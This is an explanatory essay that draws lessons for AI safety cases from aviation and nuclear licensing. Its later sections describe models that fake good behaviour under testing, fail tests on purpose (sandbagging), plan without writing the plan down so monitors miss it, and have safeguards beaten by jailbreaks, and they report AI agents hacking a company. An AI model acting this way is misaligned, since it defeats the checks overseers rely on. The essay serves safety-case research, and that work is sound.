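For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

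*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* hours without a failure, the rule of three gives 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the hourly failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without failing. To bring the bound down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to reach that total. If one failure occurred, the total needed would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation assumes that the aircraft stays the same and that the test flights resemble ordinary service.

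Fault trees seem to let engineers establish failure rates that are too low to measure directly. A failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single channel takes only 300,000 hours to demonstrate, which is realistic on test benches or in aircraft that already use the same part. The engineers then multiply two such rates to get the combined rate.

The hard part is now showing that the channels are independent. To show from experience that fewer than one failure in 10,000 affects both channels, the engineers would need to observe about 30,000 failures, none of them shared. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, that would take three billion channel-hours.

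Engineers support independence with facts about the design, such as separate power supplies and wires that run along different sides of the fuselage. They cannot simply point to a clean record, and the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), EASA's predecessor in setting European standards, warned against doing so in *System Design and Analysis*, its older guidance on the same rule. A manufacturer may occasionally argue that a dangerous failure of a single part could never realistically happen. The guidance says that a record without such a failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough" to support that argument.

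### Software gets a level instead of a rate

Metal parts crack and electronic components burn out, often at rates that engineers can measure. A programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever particular inputs trigger it. The JAA excluded software from its probability methods because nobody can tell how many errors remain after testing, or of what kind. Duplication does not help much, because two channels that run the same program on the same inputs will produce the same error at the same time.

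The FAA still accepts exhaustive testing for a simple system. Engineers may be unable to identify every state of a complex system, or there may be too many tests to run. In those cases, the manufacturer can use development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished product. This work has to be more thorough when a failure could have worse effects.

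DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has five levels. Level A applies to software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, B to hazardous, C to major and D to minor, while E is for software with no effect on safety. Suppose a program sounds a warning when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program, including the one that sounds the warning. At level B, they must also cover both outcomes of the decision, warning and no warning. Level A adds tests that change only the height, and then only the position of the wheels, to show that each can switch the warning on or off by itself.

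The manufacturer also traces each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Tracing from the code back to the requirements exposes code that no requirement calls for.

A development assurance level describes how carefully people worked, and nobody can convert level A into a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Development assurance ties that work to specific requirements and tests, which gives some protection against the empty audits that Haddon-Cave criticised. But software can meet every requirement and still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong, as with the Boeing 737 MAX software that pushed the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor.

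In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) recommend DO-178C's documentation and outside checks as a model for AI developers. They argue that these requirements have helped aviation to innovate by reducing uncertainty about liability. A developer could document its training data, tests and decisions in this way, but tracing each requirement to the code that implements it would be much harder. An engineer can find the line of code that sounds the warning, but no line in a trained model corresponds to the requirement that it refuse to help with a biological weapon. The developer can trace that requirement to training examples and tests, but not to specific code.

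### What AI models change

A developer can rank harmful outcomes by severity and set a separate limit for each without calculating any probabilities. It can also ask whether a single failure would be enough to cause the worst outcomes. The numerical part of the method is harder to apply to AI models because it depends on assumptions that hold for aircraft systems but mostly fail for AI models.

A functional hazard assessment needs a list of functions, which can be short even for complex software. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. It can fail only by giving false alerts, giving misleading information or losing the ability to predict. A general-purpose AI model has no complete list of functions, because it writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs, and its users find new uses after the release. The developer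 can list harmful outcomes instead, but without a complete list of functions to check them against, it can't easily tell what is missing.

Fault trees need failure rates, and the FAA wants these to come from the service history of the same or similar parts where possible. A model's weights are not parts that fail separately at known rates. The developer can measure how often the whole model gives a dangerous answer to a set of test prompts, but the result depends on the prompts. People who want dangerous answers will look for wording that works and share it, and the failure rate will then jump even though the model has not changed. The FAA's definition of external events, such as lightning and bird strikes, excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. An AI developer cannot leave these out, because deliberate misuse is one of the main things it has to prevent. The developer also cannot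 treat a second copy of the model as an independent check on the first, since both have the same weights and probably the same blind spots.

An airliner has a fixed operating envelope. Its flight manual limits speed, weight and other conditions, and the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft's systems work throughout that range. Regulators also have accepted figures for how often some hazards occur, such as a lavatory fire on one flight in four million. An AI model, by contrast, may receive almost any text, and a customer may connect it to tools that the developer never tested. The developer can narrow the range by restricting tools and access, but it has no comparable figures for what users will try.

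When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, it must at least consider whether the old safety assessment still applies. AI developers could do the same for every model update.

Even in aviation, some hazards lack usable probabilities. The FAA could not define suitable scenarios for calculating the failure rates of evacuation equipment, because too many different things can lead to an evacuation, so it requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. It also considers numerical probabilities impractical for jammed flight controls, so it requires the manufacturer to assume a jam in any position the controls normally reach, at almost any point in the flight, and show that the pilots can still land. Similarly, an AI developer who cannot show that users will get past a classifier less than once in a billion attempts can assume that somebody has got past it and show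 what would still prevent serious harm.

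## Nuclear licensing: design-basis faults and operating limits

An aircraft manufacturer starts with a harmful state, such as the loss of pitch control, and shows that it almost never happens. A nuclear operator does this too, but it also assumes that a fault has already happened, such as a burst pipe or a failure of the electricity grid, and shows that the plant would survive. The faults and hazards that the plant must withstand make up its design basis.

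British inspectors judge this work against the Safety Assessment Principles of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The edition in force dates from 2014 and was revised in 2020. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) opened a consultation on a replacement, and ONR expects to publish the final version in December 2026. The British figures in this section come from the draft replacement.

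### Choosing what the plant must survive

The operator begins by listing initiating faults, which are events that could give somebody a significant dose of radiation or release a significant amount of radioactive material. The list must cover equipment failures, human errors, and hazards such as fires, floods and earthquakes, in every state of the plant.

The operator then decides which of these belong in the design basis. ONR lets it leave out faults in the plant that happen less than about once in 100,000 years. For natural hazards, the operator chooses an event so severe that the yearly chance of a worse one is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. It can also leave out a fault that would do little harm even if every safety measure failed. The test is the dose in millisieverts (mSv), and the limit rises as the fault becomes rarer:

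| How often the fault happens | Limit for a person on site | Limit for a person off site |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | 200 mSv | 10 mSv |
| Once in 10,000 to 100,000 years | 500 mSv | 100 mSv |

Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 2,000 years, and without any protection a neighbour would receive 50 mSv. The off-site limit for a fault of that frequency is 10 mSv, so the burst belongs in the design basis.

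The operator has to analyse the burst from the most difficult starting state that the operating rules allow, with the worst permitted combination of equipment out for maintenance. It must also assume the worst single failure in the equipment that should respond, which is called the single failure criterion. If the plant has three emergency pumps and one may be out for repair, the operator assumes that another fails and the last pump has to cool the reactor alone.

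If that pump keeps the neighbour's dose to 2 mSv, the design meets the limit. But the dose is still well above 0.1 mSv, the level at which ONR stops looking for improvements, so inspectors will ask whether the operator could reasonably reduce it further.

An operator could try to shrink its design basis by dividing one fault into several rarer ones. A leak that happens once in 50,000 years belongs in the design basis, but if the operator divided it into ten leaks, one for each section of pipe, each would happen once in 500,000 years and be excluded. ONR tells inspectors not to accept this. An AI developer could make a misuse risk look negligible in the same way, by dividing it into many narrow scenarios.

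The operator also needs a safety margin between the conditions it expects and those that would cause damage. If the metal casing around the fuel fails at 1,200°C, a design that keeps it below 1,000°C can tolerate a 100-degree error in the calculation. A margin is less reassuring near a cliff edge, where a slightly more severe event would have far worse consequences. For example, if a flood expected to stop just below the door of a generator room rose slightly higher, it could disable every generator inside. ONR therefore expects the operator to vary its assumptions to look for cliff edges.

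### Several layers, and a plan for when they fail

Under defence in depth, the operator provides several barriers, so that if one fails another can still prevent or limit the harm. ONR uses five levels, which a plant might apply to the loss of its grid supply as follows:

| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Build separate, reliable connections to the grid |
| 2 | Notice and control abnormal operation | Reduce power when one connection fails |
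| 3 | Control design-basis faults | Start emergency generators to run the cooling pumps |
| 4 | Control severe accidents | Cool the core with portable pumps |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a release | Shelter or evacuate the neighbours |

The five levels should be independent where possible, because they offer much less protection if one event can disable them all. The same is true of the two pitch-control channels in an airliner.

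Level 4 depends on severe accident analysis, which covers accidents that the operator has argued are very unlikely. ONR requires it at the most hazardous sites because the earlier analysis may be wrong or incomplete, an event may be worse than anyone assumed, or a safety measure may fail in an unexpected way. The operator cannot exclude an accident sequence from this analysis just because it is unlikely.

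Many different faults lead to the same few severe states, such as a molten core with hydrogen building up around it, so the operator does not have to foresee every route to disaster. It can prepare for the hydrogen without knowing what started the accident. ONR sets a higher standard, called practical elimination, for accident sequences that would cause a large radioactive release, or one too early for emergency services to protect people. The operator has to show that such a sequence is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely.

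### As low as reasonably practicable

ONR also has figures for the risk that remains. It considers the risk unacceptable if a given person's yearly chance of being killed by an accident is above 1 in 10,000, and it normally pays little attention if that chance is below 1 in a million. For the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people, the figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

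An operator that meets these figures still has a legal duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), however small the risk is. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* summarises the test as two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't it do it? ONR does not accept lack of money as a reason for not doing more.

Suppose that an accident would do £1 billion of harm and has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. A new valve would halve that chance for the remaining 20 years of the plant's life. Ignoring any discount for future benefits, the valve is worth:

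£1 billion × 1/10,000 × 1/2 × 20 = £1 million

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the valve if it cost £3 million. Under ALARP, the operator may still have to buy it, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. No law sets a figure for this. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones. With a benefit of £1 million, the operator should therefore spend up to £2 million on the valve if the risk is low and up to £10 million if it is higher.

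ONR treats such sums as support for an argument but does not let an operator use them to excuse poor engineering or an intolerable risk. The sums are usually unnecessary because the operator can adopt established good practice. For a novel hazard, good practice is only a starting point, and the operator has to justify its choices in more detail. Most hazards from advanced AI models would count as novel.

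How much risk people should tolerate is a political question, and Britain is debating it. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticised an overly conservative culture and recommended that the government, not individual regulators, set the national standard. In a statement to Parliament, ministers promised an independent expert panel on the subject. ONR (2026) plans to update its risk framework after the panel reports, but its consultation draft already raises some of the levels below which inspectors stop seeking improvements. For a person off site in a design-basis accident, the level rises from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv. ONR considers risks at the new level too small to justify its attention, but the operator's duty remains.

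### What a risk calculation can decide

Design-basis analysis shows whether the plant copes with each listed fault under pessimistic assumptions. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to find out how much risk remains overall. They use realistic estimates to follow each initiating event through the possible successes and failures of the equipment that should respond.

Suppose that a plant loses its grid supply once in 20 years. Both emergency generators then fail on one occasion in 1,000, and in a tenth of those cases nobody restores power before the core overheats:

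1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or once in 200,000 years

The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all accident sequences that damage the core. The large early release frequency counts only accidents in which radioactive material escapes rapidly, before emergency measures can protect people nearby. If one in 20 accidents in the example sequence leads to such a release, the sequence adds 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the large early release frequency.

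The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses both numbers when an operator wants to change the terms of its licence. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sorts proposals by how much they would add to the core damage frequency:

| Increase per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the proposal |
|---|---|
| Less than 10⁻⁶ | Considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total |
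| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| More than 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider it |

For large early releases, every figure is ten times lower, and a proposal has to satisfy both sets of limits.

Keeping the increase in risk small is only one of five principles. The proposal must also comply with existing regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption. It must be consistent with defence in depth and keep sufficient safety margins, and the operator must monitor its effects. An operator might propose replacing an automatic pump with a portable one that staff connect by hand, and calculate a risk increase of only 5 × 10⁻⁷. The NRC could still object that the plant would rely too heavily on people to make up for weaker equipment.

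The NRC limits the role of calculated risk in its decisions because the calculation is incomplete. Analysts can estimate a range for a valve's failure rate, but they cannot put a reliable range on a hazard they have left out. The NRC also notes that no method yet exists for calculating how the quality of an organisation's management affects risk. It values defence in depth partly as protection against failures that nobody has foreseen. Even for risks that the analysis includes, the NRC treats the boundaries in the table as approximate and does not rely on a calculation alone to decide which side of a boundary a proposal falls on.

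Operators may combine several changes in one request, so that improvements offset increases in risk elsewhere, but the NRC also restricts these trades. An operator should not accept more risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in return for less risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. Although all these risks are measured in the same unit, core damage per year, the NRC still examines each hazard's contribution to the total. It does so partly because analysts assess some hazards more pessimistically than others, which can distort their apparent shares. Combining risks into one score is harder for an AI model, because its domains have no common unit of harm.

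### When the operator must shut down

In the United States, a nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set out what a shift supervisor must do when, for example, a generator will not start, so that the supervisor does not have to calculate the risk. The specifications also turn the assumptions of the safety analysis into limits. In an example from the NRC, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specifications set that pressure as the limit.

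Safety limits protect the barriers that contain radioactive material. An operator that exceeds one must shut down the reactor and cannot restart it without the NRC's permission. Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment performance required for safe operation. Under the federal rule in the eCFR, an operator that does not meet one of these conditions must shut down the reactor or follow the remedial actions in its specifications. Each required action has a completion time.

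In a letter to operators, the NRC explained that these conditions mostly preserve the single failure criterion by requiring all the redundant parts of a safety system to work. Suppose that a plant needs two emergency generators, and one fails a test at 8 a.m. on Monday. With completion times typical of American plants, the operator would face these deadlines:

| Deadline | Required action |
|---|---|
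| Monday, 9 a.m. | Check the grid connections, then repeat the check every eight hours |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Show that the other generator does not have the same fault |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | Return the failed generator to service |
| Thursday, 2 p.m. | If the repair is late, have the reactor shut down |
| Friday, 8 p.m. | If the repair is late, have the reactor cold |

Tuesday's check is meant to catch any fault that could disable both generators. If dirty fuel disabled the first, the other may have the same fuel in its tank. If both were out of action, the operator would typically have two hours to restore one before having to begin shutting down the reactor.

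The completion time is a compromise, since the plant could not withstand one more failure during those three days. Suppose that the core damage frequency is higher by 10⁻⁴ per year while the generator is out. Three days of this add:

10⁻⁴ × 3/365 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷

That is small if it happens once, but an operator that did it every month would add about 10⁻⁵ a year. ONR therefore does not accept a short duration alone as justification for a higher risk. It also warns inspectors about operators who keep extending the period because they have not finished the work.

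A shutdown loses the operator a lot of revenue, so managers have a reason to delay it. Because the licence already sets the deadline, nobody has to prove that the plant is dangerous when the deadline arrives. People can still disagree about whether a damaged generator counts as working, and NRC's *Operability Guidance* describes a process for settling that question. An AI developer could set a similar deadline for repairing its safeguards, for example by withdrawing access to a model if it cannot repair a failed misuse monitor within an hour.

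### Changes and periodic review

A safety case can become wrong when the plant or its surroundings change, even if no one breaks a rule. American operators can make some changes themselves but need a licence amendment for others. British licences contain a condition on modifications and experiments, which ONR says requires the operator to have adequate documents justifying the safety of the change.

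Checking changes one at a time can miss the combined effect of small changes, the ageing of equipment, and new research on earthquakes and floods. British operators therefore also have to review the whole safety case periodically, usually every ten years. They compare the plant with modern standards and check whether the original assumptions still hold, including those about the climate.

An old plant does not always have to meet the same safety standards as a new one. ONR may accept that an upgrade is not worthwhile if the operator has irrevocably fixed a closing date, typically no more than ten years away. Ten years would be far too long between reviews of an AI model, which may be obsolete within a year. New evidence, rather than a fixed schedule, would have to trigger the review.

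### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the three operating reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency generators started as planned. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the site.

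TEPCO originally designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on a wave that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. It raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, and the 2011 tsunami reached 14 to 15 metres there.

The flood wrecked the seawater pumps that carried heat away from the reactors, along with most of the 13 generators and many of the batteries. A few generators survived, but the water had ruined the electrical panels that connected all but one of them to the plant. The one that could still supply power stood on higher ground and helped to save reactors 5 and 6. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted, hydrogen explosions tore open three reactor buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

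The same event weakened nearly every level of defence. The site was too low to keep the water out, and the backup cooling lost its power. Without electricity, workers could not read many of their instruments and struggled to open the valves that relieve pressure. The emergency centre a few kilometres away also lost power, and its staff later had to abandon it.

TEPCO had received warnings. In 2002, a Japanese government panel concluded that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the coast, including the part opposite Fukushima. It put the chance for any one stretch at about 6% in 30 years:

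0.06 ÷ 30 = 0.002, or about 1 in 500 per year

Under ONR's draft, a plant has to withstand any natural hazard with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 or higher, so it would clearly have to withstand an earthquake 20 times more likely than that. The comparison is rough, because scientists disagreed about the earthquake's likelihood and not every such earthquake would have flooded the site. But in 2008, TEPCO's own engineers used the panel's conclusion to calculate a possible tsunami of 15.7 metres. Managers asked a professional society to study the method further and did not change the plant's defences. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

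Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance before the accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so safety problems could persist while everyone followed the formal procedures. The plant's design basis included a tsunami, but at less than half the actual height. The people responsible had seen a calculation that was almost exactly right, so the failure was not a lack of imagination.

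The correct warning is easy to pick out afterwards, and no operator can rebuild a plant after every alarming study, but TEPCO had cheaper options than a huge sea wall. It could have installed watertight doors and put a few batteries and electrical panels on higher ground. It could have seen the value of these measures without settling how likely a large tsunami was. A cliff-edge analysis would have shown that water a little above 10 metres could disable almost everything at once. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, stood on ground nearly 15 metres high and survived a tsunami of about 13 metres.

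Omitting a single accident sequence can make a risk assessment's summary numbers meaningless. Suppose the listed sequences add up to a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, but the analysts left out a flood that happens once in 1,000 years and nearly always destroys the core. The real frequency is about 100 times the calculated one, and analyzing the listed sequences more precisely would not reveal the error.

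An American operator with one broken generator typically has three days to repair it. TEPCO had no comparable deadline when it learned that an assumption it relied on to protect nearly all its generators might be wrong. Japanese regulators had no legal power to make existing plants meet new standards until after the accident. AI developers will face the same problem when someone finds a dangerous use, or a way around a safeguard, that their safety case did not consider. To avoid repeating TEPCO's delay, they would need to decide beforehand how much evidence they require to add a hazard to those their safety case covers, and what they will restrict while they investigate.

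## Safety cases written for AI models

AI developers base their safety cases on observations of what a model can do, how hard its safeguards are to bypass, and how it behaves. They rely on observation because they have no theory of their models comparable to the one that lets a nuclear engineer calculate how hot the fuel will get after a pump stops. Much of the current work goes back to two papers from 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into kinds, and Buhl and colleagues examined how developers and governments might use safety cases.

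### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

| Argument | Evidence it needs | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability to do the harm, even without safeguards | Failures on realistic tests, after evaluators have tried hard to bring out the model's abilities | A better prompt or tool, tests that miss the dangerous skill, or a model that fails on purpose |
| The model has the ability, but its safeguards prevent the harm | Measurements of the effort that skilled attackers need to get past the safeguards | A new way past them that spreads faster than the developer can respond |
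| The model has the ability, but its behaviour is trustworthy | Findings from training, testing and everyday use, plus a reliable way to detect hidden plans | A model that recognises tests or hides its reasoning |

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call the argument from safeguards "control", a term that also covers measures against a model that works against its developer. They add another argument, deference, in which the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers. Deference mostly moves the problem to another model, because the developer would first have to show that the advisers are credible.

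One safety case can combine several kinds of argument. A developer might argue that its model cannot design a pathogen, that classifiers stop people from using it to write malware, and that the model does not sabotage the code it writes for customers.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an early argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm, but they do not claim that this argument would be sufficient, even for near-future models.

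Trustworthy behaviour is the hardest to establish, because a deceptive model would also behave well whenever it expected somebody to be watching. In November 2026 Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, agreed to examine four claims about OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them. In plainer words, they are:

- training did not reward the models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developer's intentions;
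- strong tests and red teaming, which is a deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour, do not bring subversion out;
- the models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI;
- the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

A model's clean record during use inside the company is weak evidence of safety unless monitors would have noticed an attempt to cause harm. Monitors often rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If a model can plan without writing the plan down, the safety case can no longer claim that monitors would have noticed.

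### Arguing that a model cannot help hackers

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out the argument from inability for cyber attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Several of them worked at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The template is a proof of concept without results for any real model, but it shows how many separate steps are needed to get from a test score to a claim about safety.

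The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. To support it, the developer needs a case for each risk domain, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the model. It also needs a side-claim that the risks remaining in these domains, each acceptable alone, do not add up to an unacceptable total. Goemans and colleagues develop only the case for cyber attacks. They set no numerical limit on risk because they think nobody can yet reliably convert test results into such a number.

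They then divide cyber attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer can list risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

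The developer only has to test the easiest risk models, which need the least sophisticated skills. If the model cannot help with these, the reasoning goes, it is unlikely to help with anything harder. This works for people, who usually learn the easier skills first. But AI models can be good at difficult tasks while still being weak at simple ones, so the developer would have to show that its ranking of difficulty holds for models too.

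Evaluators cannot let the model attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The evaluators also need to know how people perform without the model.

Suppose that, out of 40 challenges, non-experts with only a search engine solve 6 on average and apprentices solve 18. If non-experts who also have the model solve 9, the model has helped them, but they still solve only half as many as the apprentices. The evaluators might also run the model by itself, as an agent, and find that it solves 11. They need both results because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that achieves more than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

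Each step in the argument from those scores to the claim about power grids can fail. The challenges may not resemble real infrastructure. Volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the selection.

The score of 11 might also be too low because the evaluators did not bring out the model's full ability. They should try different prompts, give it tools such as a web browser, and train it on similar tasks until further effort brings little improvement. A hostile state could still get better results from the model, since it may have a private collection of security flaws to train it on. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend a conservative limit. In the example, the developer might stop relying on inability once the agent solves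 12 challenges rather than 18.

A model could also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training it on successful solutions should reveal the hidden ability, unless the solutions are poor examples or the model does not learn to apply them to new tasks.

Novel attacks need a different argument, because nobody can test for a method nobody has thought of. The template supports the claim about them with three pieces of evidence: a system for monitoring new threats, a policy for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, with no argument in between. The gap matters because the evidence shows that the developer intends to respond to a new kind of attack, but not that it would respond before the attack did serious damage. Goemans and colleagues list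 the possibility of a late response as a defeater and leave it unresolved, along with the commercial pressure on a developer not to withdraw a model.

The template is also out of date. In 2024, its writers could say that no release of a language model had led to a novel cyber attack and that leading models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A developer whose models can do that can't rest its cybersecurity case on inability, although that argument may still work for smaller models or in other domains.

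### From red-team effort to estimated risk

A year earlier, some developers had begun to need the argument from safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, quote OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp of its high-risk level, and note that Anthropic had activated stronger safeguards for its latest release. They write a safety case for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help an amateur do large-scale harm. The developer claims that, with safeguards, the harm the assistant adds will on average stay below a threshold *T*, for which the paper gives no value.

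The case covers novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts only attempts on which a novice spends more than two weeks. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, screens both requests and answers with classifiers, checks users' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Every 24 hours, it retrains its models against new jailbreaks.

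To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need help with. A red team then tries to get the protected model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Each red-team member's results form a curve that relates hours spent to requests answered.

Constant bans would interrupt the testing, so red-team members keep their accounts and get time added to their score each time they would have been banned. A second red team tries to get around the identity checks to work out how much time to add for each ban.

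The test is useful only if the red team is at least as good as the novices. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, give them the budget and information a novice would have, and pay them a bonus for success. Red team members should own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might not try very hard to stop a profitable release.

The developer now knows how long it takes to get past the safeguards. It still has to work out whether that is long enough to matter. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers worked, describes this link as the key contribution. It uses an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what would happen anyway:

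annual risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* weeks of work. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep going, so the integral gives their average chance of success. The developer calculates the risk with no assistant and with the protected assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

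Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. A novice who sends *Q* requests a week to an unprotected model needs *r*/*Q* weeks to send *r* of them. If getting past the safeguards takes a further *E*(*r*) weeks, then:

weeks needed for the same progress = *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

An invented example shows how this affects the risk. There are 20 attempts a year, and a success causes $1 billion of damage. Half the novices give up after 10 weeks and half after 30. They can use 10 answers a week, and the safeguards delay them by one working day, or a fifth of a week, for each answer.

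With an unprotected model, 100 answers take 10 weeks. The safeguards add 20 weeks, so a novice who persists for 30 weeks now gets only as far as 10 weeks would have taken them before. A novice who gives up after 10 weeks gets about 33 answers, which used to take just over three weeks. With plausible chances of success for each amount of progress, the results might be:

| Situation | Chance of success if the novice stops after 10 weeks | Chance if the novice stops after 30 weeks | Expected successes a year |
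|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 2% | 0.22 |

The protected assistant adds 0.22 − 0.11 = 0.11 successes a year, or $110 million of expected damage. Without safeguards, it would add 1.09 successes, or $1.09 billion. The developer could release the protected assistant if *T* were $150 million, but not if *T* were $100 million.

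The number of attempts and the damage from each success are largely guesses. They multiply every row of the table equally, so they do not affect the finding that the safeguards remove about 90% of the added risk. That finding still depends on the estimated chances of success, but it is more reliable than the figure of $110 million. However, the developer has to compare the $110 million with *T* to decide whether to release the model.

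The formula also needs a correction when safeguards are very strong. If a novice needed a week to get each answer, 30 weeks of work would produce only 27 answers, and the calculated chance of success would be below 0.2%. A novice with no assistant has a 1% chance after 30 weeks, so the formula implies that releasing the assistant makes this person less dangerous. But the novice could stop using the assistant and work unaided. Unless the developer sets the unaided chance as a minimum, this false reduction in risk could cancel out real added risk from other novices.

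### When the safeguards fail after release

Many more people will attack the safeguards after release than before, and one of them may publish a universal jailbreak, a simple method that works on almost any request. In the example, expected damage from the assistant would then rise roughly tenfold. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue after release, searching social media and black markets for jailbreaks as a novice would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

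They call the month arbitrary, but they test it in a simulation. A universal jailbreak appears, and novices already partway through an attempt begin to progress faster. In one run with illustrative settings, the risk took three months to exceed *T*. The month begins when the developer notices the problem, so in that run the developer would have had about two months to notice. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more novices. A widely shared jailbreak might, which would leave the developer less time.

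The argument would not work for an attack that needs only a few answers or takes only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open question.

Every claim in the case has some support, but much of that support is ultimately expert opinion. Experts judge whether the requests are realistic, whether any other route to harm exists, and whether the assumptions in the uplift model are cautious enough. The claim that the safeguards will stay in place rests largely on the developer's own procedures. Readers can at least see which opinions and promises the conclusion depends on. Clymer and colleagues also describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain settings.

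The case also needs evidence that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does after release. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could argue that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to show this again for each new model. OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which work must stop.

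### What developers write now

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends a structured safety document before anyone starts or continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI published the paper on 28 September 2026, as it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over the results of the model's alignment tests.

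The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers should find and repair training tasks that reward cheating. They should also not give automated graders access to the model's chain of thought, so that training does not teach the model to hide its reasoning. For containment, they should strengthen the closed environments in which models run, attack those environments to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter. For monitoring, they should have a system that catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. This time limit works much like the completion times in a nuclear plant's technical specifications.

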